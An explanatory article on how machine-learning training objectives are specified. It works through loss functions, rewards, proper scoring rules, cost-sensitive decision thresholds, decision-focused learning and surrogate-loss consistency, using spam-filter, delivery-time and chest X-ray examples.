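# How to specify what a learning machine optimises, in classification and beyond it

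## What a training objective is

A training objective is the number that a machine-learning procedure lowers or raises as it adjusts a system. Engineers use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write out, such as spam filtering. Most people recognise junk mail at a glance, but a written list of rules for catching it grows, the rules start to contradict each other, and the senders keep changing their wording. Engineers can instead collect messages that people have already sorted, write a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, and have a computer search for the numbers that make the program sort those messages well.

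Somebody has to supply a numerical measure of how well the program performs, because the computer can only choose between two versions of the program by comparing two numbers. Under Mitchell's 1997 definition, which the textbook chapter *Machine Learning Basics* repeats, a program learns when its performance at some class of tasks, according to a stated performance measure, improves with experience.

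### Parameters, data and one step of training

The adjustable numbers are the *parameters*, which another textbook chapter, *Introduction*, likens to knobs. The program with its knobs in a fixed position is a *model*, and the sorted messages are the *training data*. *Spambase* (1999), a public collection from the University of California, Irvine, holds 4,601 messages. Each comes as 57 numbers, such as the percentage of its words that are "remove", plus a label for spam or not spam. The legitimate messages came from work and personal mail, so the word "george" and the area code 650 are signs of legitimate mail in this collection. A filter fitted to it will probably rely on them, even if they aren't signs of legitimate mail for its next user.

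A *loss* is a penalty for one output, and the training objective is usually the average penalty over the data. For a model with parameter w and n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ, it is

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ loss(output for xᵢ, yᵢ).

*Gradient descent* lowers this average in small steps. Each step computes the slope of L, which is how fast L changes as w increases, and moves w slightly in the direction that lowers L.

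A spam filter with one parameter, w, can be worked by hand. Let x be the number of words in a message that appear on a short list of suspicious words. The output is w·x, and the message goes to the spam folder if the output is above 0.5. The training data are a legitimate message with one suspicious word (x = 1, y = 0), a spam message with two (x = 2, y = 1) and a spam message with three (x = 3, y = 1). The loss is the squared difference between the output and the label y. The slope of the average loss with respect to w is (2/3) · Σ xᵢ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ).

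If w starts at 0, the slope is (2/3) · (0 − 2 − 3), or about −3.33, so L falls as w grows. The *learning rate*, a number the engineer picks, sets the length of the step. With a rate of 0.06, the new w is 0 − 0.06 × (−3.33) = 0.2. The second step repeats the calculation from w = 0.2.

| | w | Outputs | Average loss | Messages misfiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.667 | 2 |
| After step 1 | 0.200 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.187 | 1 |
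| After step 2 | 0.288 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.86 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Lowest loss | 0.357 | 0.36, 0.71, 1.07 | 0.071 | 0 |

Training a larger model uses the same step with one slope per parameter, and the slopes are usually estimated from a small random batch of examples. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes text classifiers with a weight for each of 47,152 vocabulary words, and neural networks for speech with tens of millions of parameters. The leading language models have more than a trillion, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. The toy filter's loss has a single lowest point, which gradient descent will approach, but for a neural network nobody can guarantee more than a good approximate solution.

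### Goal, target measure and training objective

Raising w from 0 to 0.01 lowers the average loss, but the number of misfiled messages, in the last column of the table, stays at two. This count drops to one when w passes 1/6 and to zero when w passes 1/4, then rises to one when w passes 1/2, because the filter then misfiles the legitimate message. Between those points the slope of the count is zero, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust w. Designers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and use the count to judge the result.

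People often use the word "objective" for any of three things that are worth distinguishing. The *goal* is what the designer wants, stated in words. Here, it is to keep junk out of the inbox without losing mail the owner needs. The *target measure* is the quantity the designer would use to judge the finished filter, whether or not a machine can train on it. An obvious choice is the share of new messages that the filter misfiles. The *training objective* is the number that training optimises, which in the toy case is the average squared difference over three old messages.

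Even if the objective and the target measure had the same formula, they would differ in their data. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, separates the *empirical risk*, the average loss over the examples at hand, from the *expected risk*, the average over everything the same source of data could produce. A designer cares about the expected risk but cannot compute it, because nobody knows the full distribution of future mail. The empirical risk is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that agrees with the expected risk only in part. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the term *generalisation gap* for the amount by which the empirical risk understates the expected risk. Bottou and colleagues describe the extreme case of a program that stores every training message with its label and answers arbitrarily on everything else. It scores perfectly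 on the training data but offers no assurance about tomorrow's mail. The usual precaution is to split the examples, fit candidates on one part, choose between them on another, and estimate the winner's performance on messages used in neither step.

The distance between the goal and the target measure is harder to see, because no formula connects them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) built a filter from 481 spam and 618 legitimate messages that one of them had received. They trained it largely by counting how often particular words occurred in each kind of message. The best version correctly sorted 91.2% of messages held back from training, compared with 56.2% for letting every message through. By that measure, the filter clearly succeeded.

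The researchers then counted each blocked legitimate message as heavily as 9 missed spam messages, to represent a system that returns blocked mail and asks the sender to post it again. Weighted accuracy was still higher with the filter, at 97.2% against 92.0% without one. For a system that deletes blocked mail outright, they raised the weight to 999 and made the filter block messages far less readily. The best filter then scored 99.48%, below the 99.92% for no filter, because losing a single legitimate message counted more than leaving all 481 spam messages in the inbox. Whether the filter was worth having therefore depended on what the mail system did with blocked messages, which the training data did not record. UCI reports a similar tension for Spambase, where typical filters misclassify about 7% of messages, but a filter that must never block a legitimate message lets 20–25% of the spam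 through.

*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to practice at Google, defines a metric as any number one cares about, and an objective as a metric that the algorithm is optimising. In its example, an engineer named Alice improves a model that predicts which apps people will install. Her training loss drops, and installs go up in a live experiment, but daily active users fall by 5% and the team declines to launch. Zinkevich adds that team members often cannot agree on the "true" objective, and that often there isn't one. That seems right, so a designer may have to decide on the goal while choosing the measure.

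AI safety researchers often use a different vocabulary. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call what the designer wants the ideal specification, what the designer writes down the design specification, and what the system does once deployed the revealed specification. Their scheme has no separate term for a target measure, and this omission matters because a designer who cannot train on a measure can still test with it. It does distinguish the written objective from the resulting behaviour. Training changes parameters so that a number improves, but whether the trained system in any sense wants that number to improve is disputed.

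### Classification, and what changes beyond it

Spam filtering in this form is *classification*, the simplest case. The list of labels is fixed, each input has one right label, and the designer can count errors. The *zero-one error* is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average over a set of messages is the fraction misclassified, and Weissmann shows that its expected value is the probability of a wrong prediction. Rudner and Toner observe that a good-enough proxy is easy to find for many of the tasks on which machine learning has advanced most. Their first example is image classification.

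These conveniences disappear one at a time as the mail program takes on more demanding tasks. If it predicts how many minutes a message will take to deal with, its output is a number (this task is called *regression*) and its errors vary in size. For a four-minute message, a guess of five minutes is a much smaller error than a guess of sixty. If the program drafts a reply, thousands of different replies would do, so there is no single right answer to compare with, and a penalty for departing from one sample reply would punish good drafts along with bad ones. If it runs the inbox for a month, it takes a series of actions, such as unsubscribing from lists and answering people. Its choices affect what arrives next, and the consequences of a poor choice may appear weeks later.

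When there is no answer key, a program, people or a second model can supply the score. A program can sometimes do this by, for instance, checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. Rudner and Toner describe an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human judgments about which of two videos looked more like a backflip. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method in which a second model, called a reward model, scores each text that a language model produces, and the score helps determine how the language model's parameters are updated. Each of these scorers is a proxy and has its own errors.

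### Loss, reward and fitness

The three main forms of training objective are losses, rewards and fitness measures. Training minimises a loss and maximises a reward or fitness measure, but this is only a convention, since flipping the sign turns one problem into the other. The important differences are in what the designer has to provide and how much feedback the learning procedure receives.

| Form | What it needs | What it scores | What reaches the learner |
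|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Usually a known answer for each example | One output against that answer | A direction and a size of change for every parameter |
| Reward | A score for each output or action | What the system actually tried | How good the attempt was, with no indication of what would have been better |
| Fitness measure | A score for each whole candidate | A complete system or design | Which candidates did better than others |

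A program that sorts mail into twenty folders can be trained with known answers or with rewards. If the right folder for a message is known, that one message and a suitable loss are enough to work out how to make the right folder more likely and the other nineteen less likely. *Reinforcement learning* uses rewards instead, making outputs more likely when they receive higher rewards. If the program tries folder 7 and receives a reward of 0, folder 7 becomes less likely relative to choices that received more, but the program can't tell which of the other nineteen folders was right until it tries that folder.

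A fitness measure is even coarser, giving one score to an entire filter. An evolutionary search keeps the filters that score highest and makes altered copies of them. On the three messages of the toy example, filters with w = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 sort one, two, three and two messages correctly. The search would keep 0.3 and might try 0.27 and 0.34 next. It doesn't need a slope, so it can use the plain count of correct messages, which is useless for gradient descent. Training on rewards also needs only the score, not the slope of whatever produced it. Both methods therefore let a designer bring the training objective closer to the target measure, but each trial gives less information.

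With long texts, the difference in information becomes very large. A language model is first trained to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. The text supplies the right answer, so every token yields a loss. Reinforcement learning for the same models typically yields one score at the end of an attempt, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (Beren, 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*). Thinking Machines assume that each scored attempt provides one bit of information. On that assumption, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, provide 5.3 million. For attempts thousands of tokens long, they estimate that reinforcement learning provides about a thousand times less information per token than a loss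 with known answers.

The estimate is rough, but it has some experimental support. A right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome was predictable. If rewards provide so little information, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines found that training an add-on of about 3 million parameters on mathematics rewards worked as well as adjusting every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model. Beren finds it puzzling that reinforcement learning succeeds with so little information. Its success depends on some attempts going better than others. In the Thinking Machines experiments, the training procedure compared each attempt with the average for its problem, so a problem on which all 32 attempts failed had no effect on the model.

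## Choosing what a prediction should report and what its errors cost

Even when every training example has a known answer, a designer has to choose how heavily to penalise each wrong output. The choice matters most when identical inputs lead to different outcomes. Suppose a courier's records contain five deliveries to the same street at the same hour, which took 10, 10, 10, 20 and 50 minutes. If the records show no other differences between them, a model has to give one answer for all five, and the loss determines which answer is best.

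### The summary that a loss picks out

Squared loss charges the square of the error, and absolute loss charges its size. *Pinball loss* charges the two directions at different rates. At level 0.9 it costs 0.9 for each minute that a delivery runs past the prediction, and 0.1 for each minute that it comes in under. These are the average losses over the five deliveries for three possible answers:

| Answer | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Pinball loss at 0.9 |
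|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 340 | **10** | 9 |
| 20 minutes | **240** | 12 | 6 |
| 50 minutes | 1,140 | 30 | **3** |

No answer outside the table gives a lower total than the bold entries. For squared loss, the slope of the total with respect to the answer a is 2·Σ(a − yᵢ), here 2(5a − 100). This is negative below 20 and positive above, so the total is lowest at 20, the mean. The same algebra shows that the mean minimises total squared loss for any set of outcomes.

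For absolute loss, a slight increase in *a* adds to the error on every delivery quicker than *a* and takes the same amount off the error on every slower one. The slope of the total loss is therefore the number of quicker deliveries minus the number of slower ones. Below 10 minutes the slope is 0 − 5, and between 10 and 20 it is 3 − 2, so the total is lowest at 10, the median. Pinball loss multiplies the number of quicker deliveries by 0.1 and the number of slower ones by 0.9. Between 20 and 50 minutes the slope is 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, so the total keeps falling until *a* reaches 50. That is the 0.9 *quantile*, the smallest number that at least 90% of the deliveries do not exceed.

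All three predictions are correct, but for different purposes. A dispatcher planning a driver's day needs the mean, because five deliveries at 20 minutes each add up to the 100 minutes they take in total. A customer who is told "10 minutes" will wait longer two times in five, so a promise to customers should be closer to the quantile.

People who compare forecasts often ignore this. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the data arose and gave the true mean each day, a pessimist always said 0.05, and an optimist always said 5. The informed forecaster won on squared error. The pessimist won narrowly on absolute error and by a factor of about 18 on absolute percentage error. The optimist won when the error was a percentage of the forecast instead of the actual value. In three of the four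 business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error, which favours forecasts that are far too low. He recommends either telling forecasters the loss in advance or asking for a named summary and using a loss that fits it.

More than one loss can fit. Savage proved in 1971 that, among suitably smooth losses, those with the mean as their best answer are the ones of the form

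loss(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where x is the prediction, y the outcome and φ a convex function, meaning one whose graph bends upward. Taking φ(y) = y² gives squared loss. All these losses agree on the ideal answer, but they price departures from it differently, so the choice between them still matters for a model too crude to reach the ideal.

A summary of a distribution is *elicitable* if, for some loss, it is the only answer that minimises the expected loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that means and quantiles are elicitable but the variance is not. Suppose deliveries always take 10 minutes on one street and 50 on another. The variance is 0 on each street, so a loss that elicited the variance would be lowest at the answer 0 on both. If a fair coin decides which street a parcel goes to, the expected loss is the average of the losses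 on the two streets, so it is also lowest at 0, but the variance is now 400.

A model can get round this by predicting two numbers, the mean and the mean of the squares. The variance is the second minus the square of the first, which for the five deliveries is 640 − 400 = 240. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) uses the variance as an example of a summary obtained by transforming others. Gneiting proves a similar negative result for the average of the worst outcomes, such as the mean delay among the slowest tenth of deliveries. Financial firms widely use this average, called conditional value-at-risk, to measure risk.

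### Stating a probability

If the customer only wants to know whether the parcel will be late, the outcome y is 1 for late and 0 for on time. Its mean is the probability of lateness, so a loss that elicits the mean elicits an honest probability. A *proper scoring rule* scores stated probabilities so that the expected score is best when the forecaster states the true probability. It is *strictly* proper if only the true probability achieves that best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write such rules as rewards.

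Written as losses, the two standard examples for a stated probability p are

- Brier loss: (p − y)²
- log loss: −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

If the true chance is q, the expected Brier loss for a prediction p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), so it is lowest at p = q. For log loss the slope is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is also zero at p = q. Expected absolute loss, q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, can be lowest at a different p. When q = 0.7, it equals 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1.

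| Stated chance (true chance 0.7) | Brier loss | Log loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

Training on absolute loss would thus teach a model to report 70% chances as certainties. Improper scores also appear in serious work. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion for choosing between statistical models that adds a model's stated variance to its squared error. A forecaster can always improve this score by claiming to have no uncertainty, although the variance term looks like a sensible penalty for vagueness. The zero-one error used for the spam filter has a milder flaw. It is proper but not strictly proper, because when the true chance is 0.7, every stated probability above 0.5 scores the same.

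For yes-or-no events, Savage's theorem can be pictured with a strictly convex curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. A forecaster who states p is paid according to the tangent to the curve at p, receiving its height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not. If the true chance is q, the expected payment is the tangent's height at q. Each tangent touches the curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else, so the expected payment is highest when p = q. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild technical conditions, every strictly proper rule has this form. The curve −p(1 − p) yields the Brier score, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) yields the log score.

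Proper scoring rules reward informative predictions as well as honest ones. Suppose half of all parcels have a 0.9 chance of being late and the other half a 0.5 chance. A model that predicts 0.7 for every parcel is calibrated, since 70% of them do arrive late, and its expected Brier loss is 0.21. A model that can tell the two kinds apart and predicts 0.9 and 0.5 is also calibrated, but its expected loss is 0.17. Designers have built the same incentive to be informative into rewards for language models that state their confidence.

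### From the costs of errors to a threshold

A probability does not yet settle what to do. Take a program that reads chest X-rays and flags patients for pneumonia treatment, and suppose a missed case is 99 times as costly as a false alarm. If the chance of pneumonia is p, flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 and not flagging has an expected cost of p × 99. Flagging is cheaper when 1 − p < 99p, which means when p exceeds 0.01. In general the threshold is

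cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

When the probability of illness is 3%, the expected loss is 0.97 for flagging the patient and 2.97 for not flagging, so the program should flag the patient despite a 97% chance that they are healthy. By the same formula, the spam researchers who counted one deleted legitimate message as 999 missed spam messages needed a filter that blocks a message only when its probability of being spam is above 99.9%.

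The costs of errors can differ from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40% and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, and it can use the same model to estimate that chance for both.

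Elkan also warns against measuring costs from shifting baselines. A well-known loan dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. But a refused applicant brings the bank the same cash flow whether or not they would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The error doesn't change the lending threshold here, because the bank should lend when the chance of repayment is above 5/6 under either accounting. It does distort comparisons between groups of customers. A group of four customers, one for each combination of lending decision and repayment outcome, leaves the bank 8 units worse off than a group of four who borrow and repay, but the difference is only 6 under the dataset's costs.

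The two standard scoring rules also differ in how they weight decision thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result of Schervish (1989) that every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of decision problems, one for each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 101 at 0.01 and 4 at 0.5. A designer who expects to act at a threshold of 1% therefore has a reason to prefer the log score, which penalises mistakes among small probabilities much more heavily.

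All this depends on the probabilities being right. If a model gives a probability of 0.5% for patients whose true risk is 2%, following the rule means sending them home at an expected cost of 1.98 each instead of 0.98. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes this point about fixed thresholds, and adds that the usual methods force a decision on every case. With trustworthy probabilities, it is easy to add a third option, such as review by a doctor. If a review has a cost of 0.5 on the same scale and always gives the right answer, it has the lowest expected cost for any probability between about 0.5% and 50%.

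### Weighting the loss or adjusting afterwards

A designer can apply the 99-to-1 ratio during training or after it. Weighted training multiplies the loss on every pneumonia image by 99. Alternatively, the designer can train the model on the plain log loss and then apply the ratio to its probabilities.

In theory the two routes lead to the same decisions. Under the weighted log loss, the best output for a patient whose true chance is q is no longer q but

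99q / (99q + 1 − q).

At q = 0.01 this equals 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 on the weighted model flags the same patients as a threshold of 0.01 on the unweighted one. Elkan proved the matching result for changing the data instead of the loss. Keeping 1/99 of the negative examples moves a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.01. He advised against this, arguing that it has little effect on the two kinds of classifier he studied, and recommended learning from the data as given and applying the costs at the end.

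Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that weighting can be harmful. They trained a 121-layer neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with none, and fine-tuned another kind of network, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. In most tasks they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. For the photographs they chose the class that was hardest for the network, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They scaled the weights so that both routes started from the same expected loss, ran each version five times, and took each run's best result on the test images.

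They scored both routes on the weighted loss, which weighted training minimises. They also computed *classification utility*, which credits each correct final label with the weight of its class and is closer to the target measure. The figures are averages over the five runs.

| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, trained with weights | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
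|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, rarer ones more | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

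Adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven tasks, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In six of the seven, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The gains in utility were smaller, and there were none for two diseases. This is partly to be expected, because a better probability changes the final label only if it crosses a threshold. The utility figures are also noisy, since pneumonia makes up about 0.3% of the training images and a few heavily weighted cases can move the score.

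A designer who trains without weights still has to adjust the model's outputs for the costs of errors. For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored the unweighted model's outputs without that adjustment, and weighted training did significantly better.

Their explanation separates two roles of a loss during training: *choosing* what to output given what the model can already tell about an image, and *learning* to tell more. Weights of 99 to 1 get the choosing right but weaken the reward for learning over most of the probability range. Suppose a model improves enough to correct its estimate of a patient's probability from 20% to 60%. Under the plain loss, its best output moves from 0.2 to 0.6. Under the weighted loss, it moves only from 0.96 to 0.99, so finding the features that distinguish a 60% patient from a 20% one reduces the loss very little. In the extreme case where only one class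 has any weight, the best output is always that class and there is nothing to learn.

Autor and colleagues concede that, as an exception to their theory, the weighted loss can reward learning more strongly than the unweighted loss at extreme probabilities. When a disease is rare, many patients have very low probabilities. Part of the result may also have a more ordinary explanation. By the frequencies in the paper, the training set held roughly 190 pneumonia images out of 64,000, and a weight of 99 gives those images nearly a quarter of the total weight, so the fit depends heavily on their quirks. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical account because it would predict that the unweighted model wins even without adjusting its outputs. That seems too quick, because a model can contain better information and still need its outputs adjusted before they score well.

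The size of the effect also depends on the task. All seven tests had several classes, but many real decisions are yes-or-no. When three of the same researchers earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question, they found differences that were statistically significant but small in practical terms.

### Training on the cost of the decision

Operations researchers have argued for going in the opposite direction and putting the decision itself into the loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, consider problems where a model predicts costs, such as travel times on every road in a city, and a solver then picks the cheapest plan. Ordinary training minimises the error in the predicted times. Their loss measures how much the resulting plan loses:

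loss(ĉ, c) = cost of the plan chosen using the predictions ĉ − cost of the best possible plan,

with both costs worked out from the true values c. This approach is called *decision-focused learning*.

For example, a driver can choose between a motorway that always takes 30 minutes and a back road whose time depends on traffic. The designer has decided to predict the back road's time as a linear function of traffic.

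| Traffic level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time on the back road | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Line with the lowest squared loss | 4 | 28 | 52 | 76 |
| Another line (10 × level − 5) | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 |

The first line has the smallest total squared error of any straight line, 1,920. At traffic level 3, however, it predicts 52 minutes, so the driver takes the motorway and loses 10 minutes. The second line has a total squared error of 4,500, more than twice as large, but a driver who follows its predictions always takes the faster road. Elmachtoub and Grigas write that training on the decision produces "better" wrong predictions. Liu's (2026) tutorial, *Decision-Focused Learning*, likewise starts from the observation that more accurate predictions do not in general lead to better decisions.

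Like the count of misfiled messages, the decision loss changes only in jumps, when the plan changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother-behaved surrogate, the SPO+ loss, which becomes the hinge loss used in classification when the decision is a simple two-way choice. They proved that the surrogate is consistent when the true costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. This guarantee would not cover delivery times like the five above, which are not symmetric. In their shortest-path experiments, the advantage over ordinary training grew as the model became less able to represent the truth. Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, later bounded how much decision error can remain once the surrogate is close to its minimum.

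In the driver's example, the wrong choices came from restricting the model to a straight line. A model that could predict each traffic level separately would fit 20, 20, 20 and 100 under squared loss, and its predictions would lead the driver to the right road every time. More generally, when a plan's cost is a sum of uncertain costs, the best plan depends only on their means, and predicting the mean minimises expected squared loss. With a flexible enough model and enough data, ignoring the decision during training therefore doesn't lead to worse plans.

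Predicting first and optimising afterwards can even give better decisions than integrated training. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves this for a broad class of nonlinear problems when the model class contains the truth and data are plentiful. The advantage holds for the whole distribution of losses as well as the average. When the model class does not contain the truth, integrated training does better. Elmachtoub, Lam and Lan (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, find a similar pattern for finite samples, though predicting first can still do better when the model is only slightly wrong.

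The same condition applies to weighted classification. According to *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2010), applying a threshold to an unweighted model is the best approach with unlimited data, provided the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, the best parameters depend on the cost ratio, so a model fitted without the costs will be inaccurate where accuracy matters to the decision. The paper concludes from tests on several real data sets that weighting is the better method. This doesn't contradict Autor and colleagues if the better method can differ between models.

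Decision-focused training has practical drawbacks even where the theory favours it. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, attribute its instability to a loss with flat stretches and sharp changes. They use the ordinary prediction loss to guide the early steps, then gradually reduce its influence, which gave promising results on three optimisation problems. *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025) warns that decision-focused training carries a greater risk of overfitting to the data used in the optimisation step.

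One test took place outside the laboratory, at ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of them stop listening, and staff have time to phone only a few. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe a model that predicts how likely each woman is to start or stop listening, with and without a call. A scheduling rule turns those predictions into a weekly call list. The researchers trained one version of the model to predict past listening as accurately as possible, and another to maximise the listening that its call lists would have produced, as estimated from past records.

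They then assigned 9,000 mothers at random to three equal groups and, for six weeks, phoned 300 a week in each of the two groups that received calls. In the group without calls, the fall in listening added up to 1,765 lost weeks of engagement. The version trained for accuracy prevented 181 of these, or 10%, and the decision-focused version prevented 560, or about 31%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In an earlier trial with 23,003 mothers, a version trained for accuracy cut the losses by 32%, so the same method's results differed between the two trials by about as much as the two methods' results differed in this one.

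Training directly on the decision suits a task like predicting a mother's habits from her age, income and education, where no model will come close to the truth and the few predictions near the cut-off for a call matter far more than the rest. For a flexible model with ample data and reliable probabilities, it is better to train with a proper scoring rule and adjust for the costs afterwards, which also lets the designer change the costs without retraining. A large network with 190 examples of the disease it has to find is an intermediate case. The designer can train it both ways and compare the costs of the resulting decisions on patients that neither version has seen, but the X-ray study's test set would have held only about 55 cases of pneumonia for this comparison.

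## Replacing a measure that cannot be optimised directly

A designer who needs only the right label, not probabilities, still has to train on a surrogate loss instead of the number of mistakes. Gradient descent cannot minimise that number because, as the toy spam filter showed, it is flat except where it jumps. Searching without gradients is also hard, because finding the parameters with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable for many kinds of model.

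### Margins and three common losses

Let the two labels be +1 and −1, and let the model output a score f(x) whose sign is the predicted label. The *margin* is m = y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and its size is the distance of the score from zero. Three surrogates are in wide use:

| Margin | Error | Hinge: max(0, 1 − m) | Logistic: ln(1 + e^(−m)) | Exponential: e^(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
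| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

A margin of zero counts as an error here. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, logistic regression the logistic loss, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, the exponential loss. All three are convex in the margin. If the score is linear in the parameters, the average loss is convex in the parameters too, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. The losses differ most when the margin is large and negative. At a margin of −10, the hinge and logistic losses are about 11 and 10, but the exponential loss is about 22,000, so a single mislabelled example can dominate training.

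The logistic loss is the log loss from the previous section, with the stated probability written as 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), so it is a proper scoring rule as well as a surrogate for the error count.

### When the surrogate picks the right label

A surrogate is consistent if driving its expected value to the minimum also drives the error rate to the minimum, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) proved in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that a convex margin loss φ is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. All three losses in the table meet this condition, as does the squared difference that trained the toy filter, which becomes (1 − m)²/4 when the labels are rescaled to ±1.

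To see why the slope at zero decides the matter, take a group of inputs that look identical to the model, of which a share q have the label +1. If the model gives them the score a, the expected loss is

q·φ(a) + (1 − q)·φ(−a).

At a = 0 the slope of this expression is (2q − 1)·φ′(0). If q is 0.7 and φ′(0) is −1, the slope is −0.4, so the loss falls as the score rises above zero. A convex curve that is falling at zero has its lowest point to the right of zero, so the best score is positive, which matches the more likely label, +1. When q is below one half, the slope at zero is positive and the best score is negative.

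A kink at zero breaks this argument. Bartlett and colleagues give an example in which the loss is e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above. This loss is convex and always decreasing, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. If q = 0.6, raising the score slightly above zero increases the expected loss at a rate of −0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, and lowering it slightly below zero increases the expected loss at a rate of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. The best score is therefore exactly zero. The same is true for every q between one third and two thirds. A model trained to the minimum gives all these inputs a score of zero, so the score doesn't show which label is more likely.

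Kinks elsewhere do not harm consistency, including the hinge loss's kink at a margin of 1. But the best score under the hinge loss is +1 for every q above one half, so a designer cannot tell from it whether q is 0.55 or 0.99. Under the logistic loss, the best score is ln(q/(1 − q)), from which the designer can calculate q. The hinge loss is therefore a poor choice for someone who plans to adjust after training for how serious each kind of error is.

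### How much error a small excess allows

Real training stops short of the minimum, so a designer also needs to know how much error can remain when the surrogate is close to its lowest value. Call the gap between a model's error rate and the lowest rate any classifier could achieve its *excess error*, and define the *excess surrogate loss* in the same way. Bartlett and colleagues proved that

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

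where ψ(θ) is 1 − √(1 − θ²) for the exponential loss and simply θ for the hinge loss. Suppose the excess surrogate loss is 0.02. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most 0.02. For the exponential loss, 1 − √(1 − θ²) = 0.02 gives θ² = 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, so the excess error can be as large as 0.20. To guarantee an excess error of 0.02, the exponential loss would have to come within 0.0002 of its minimum.

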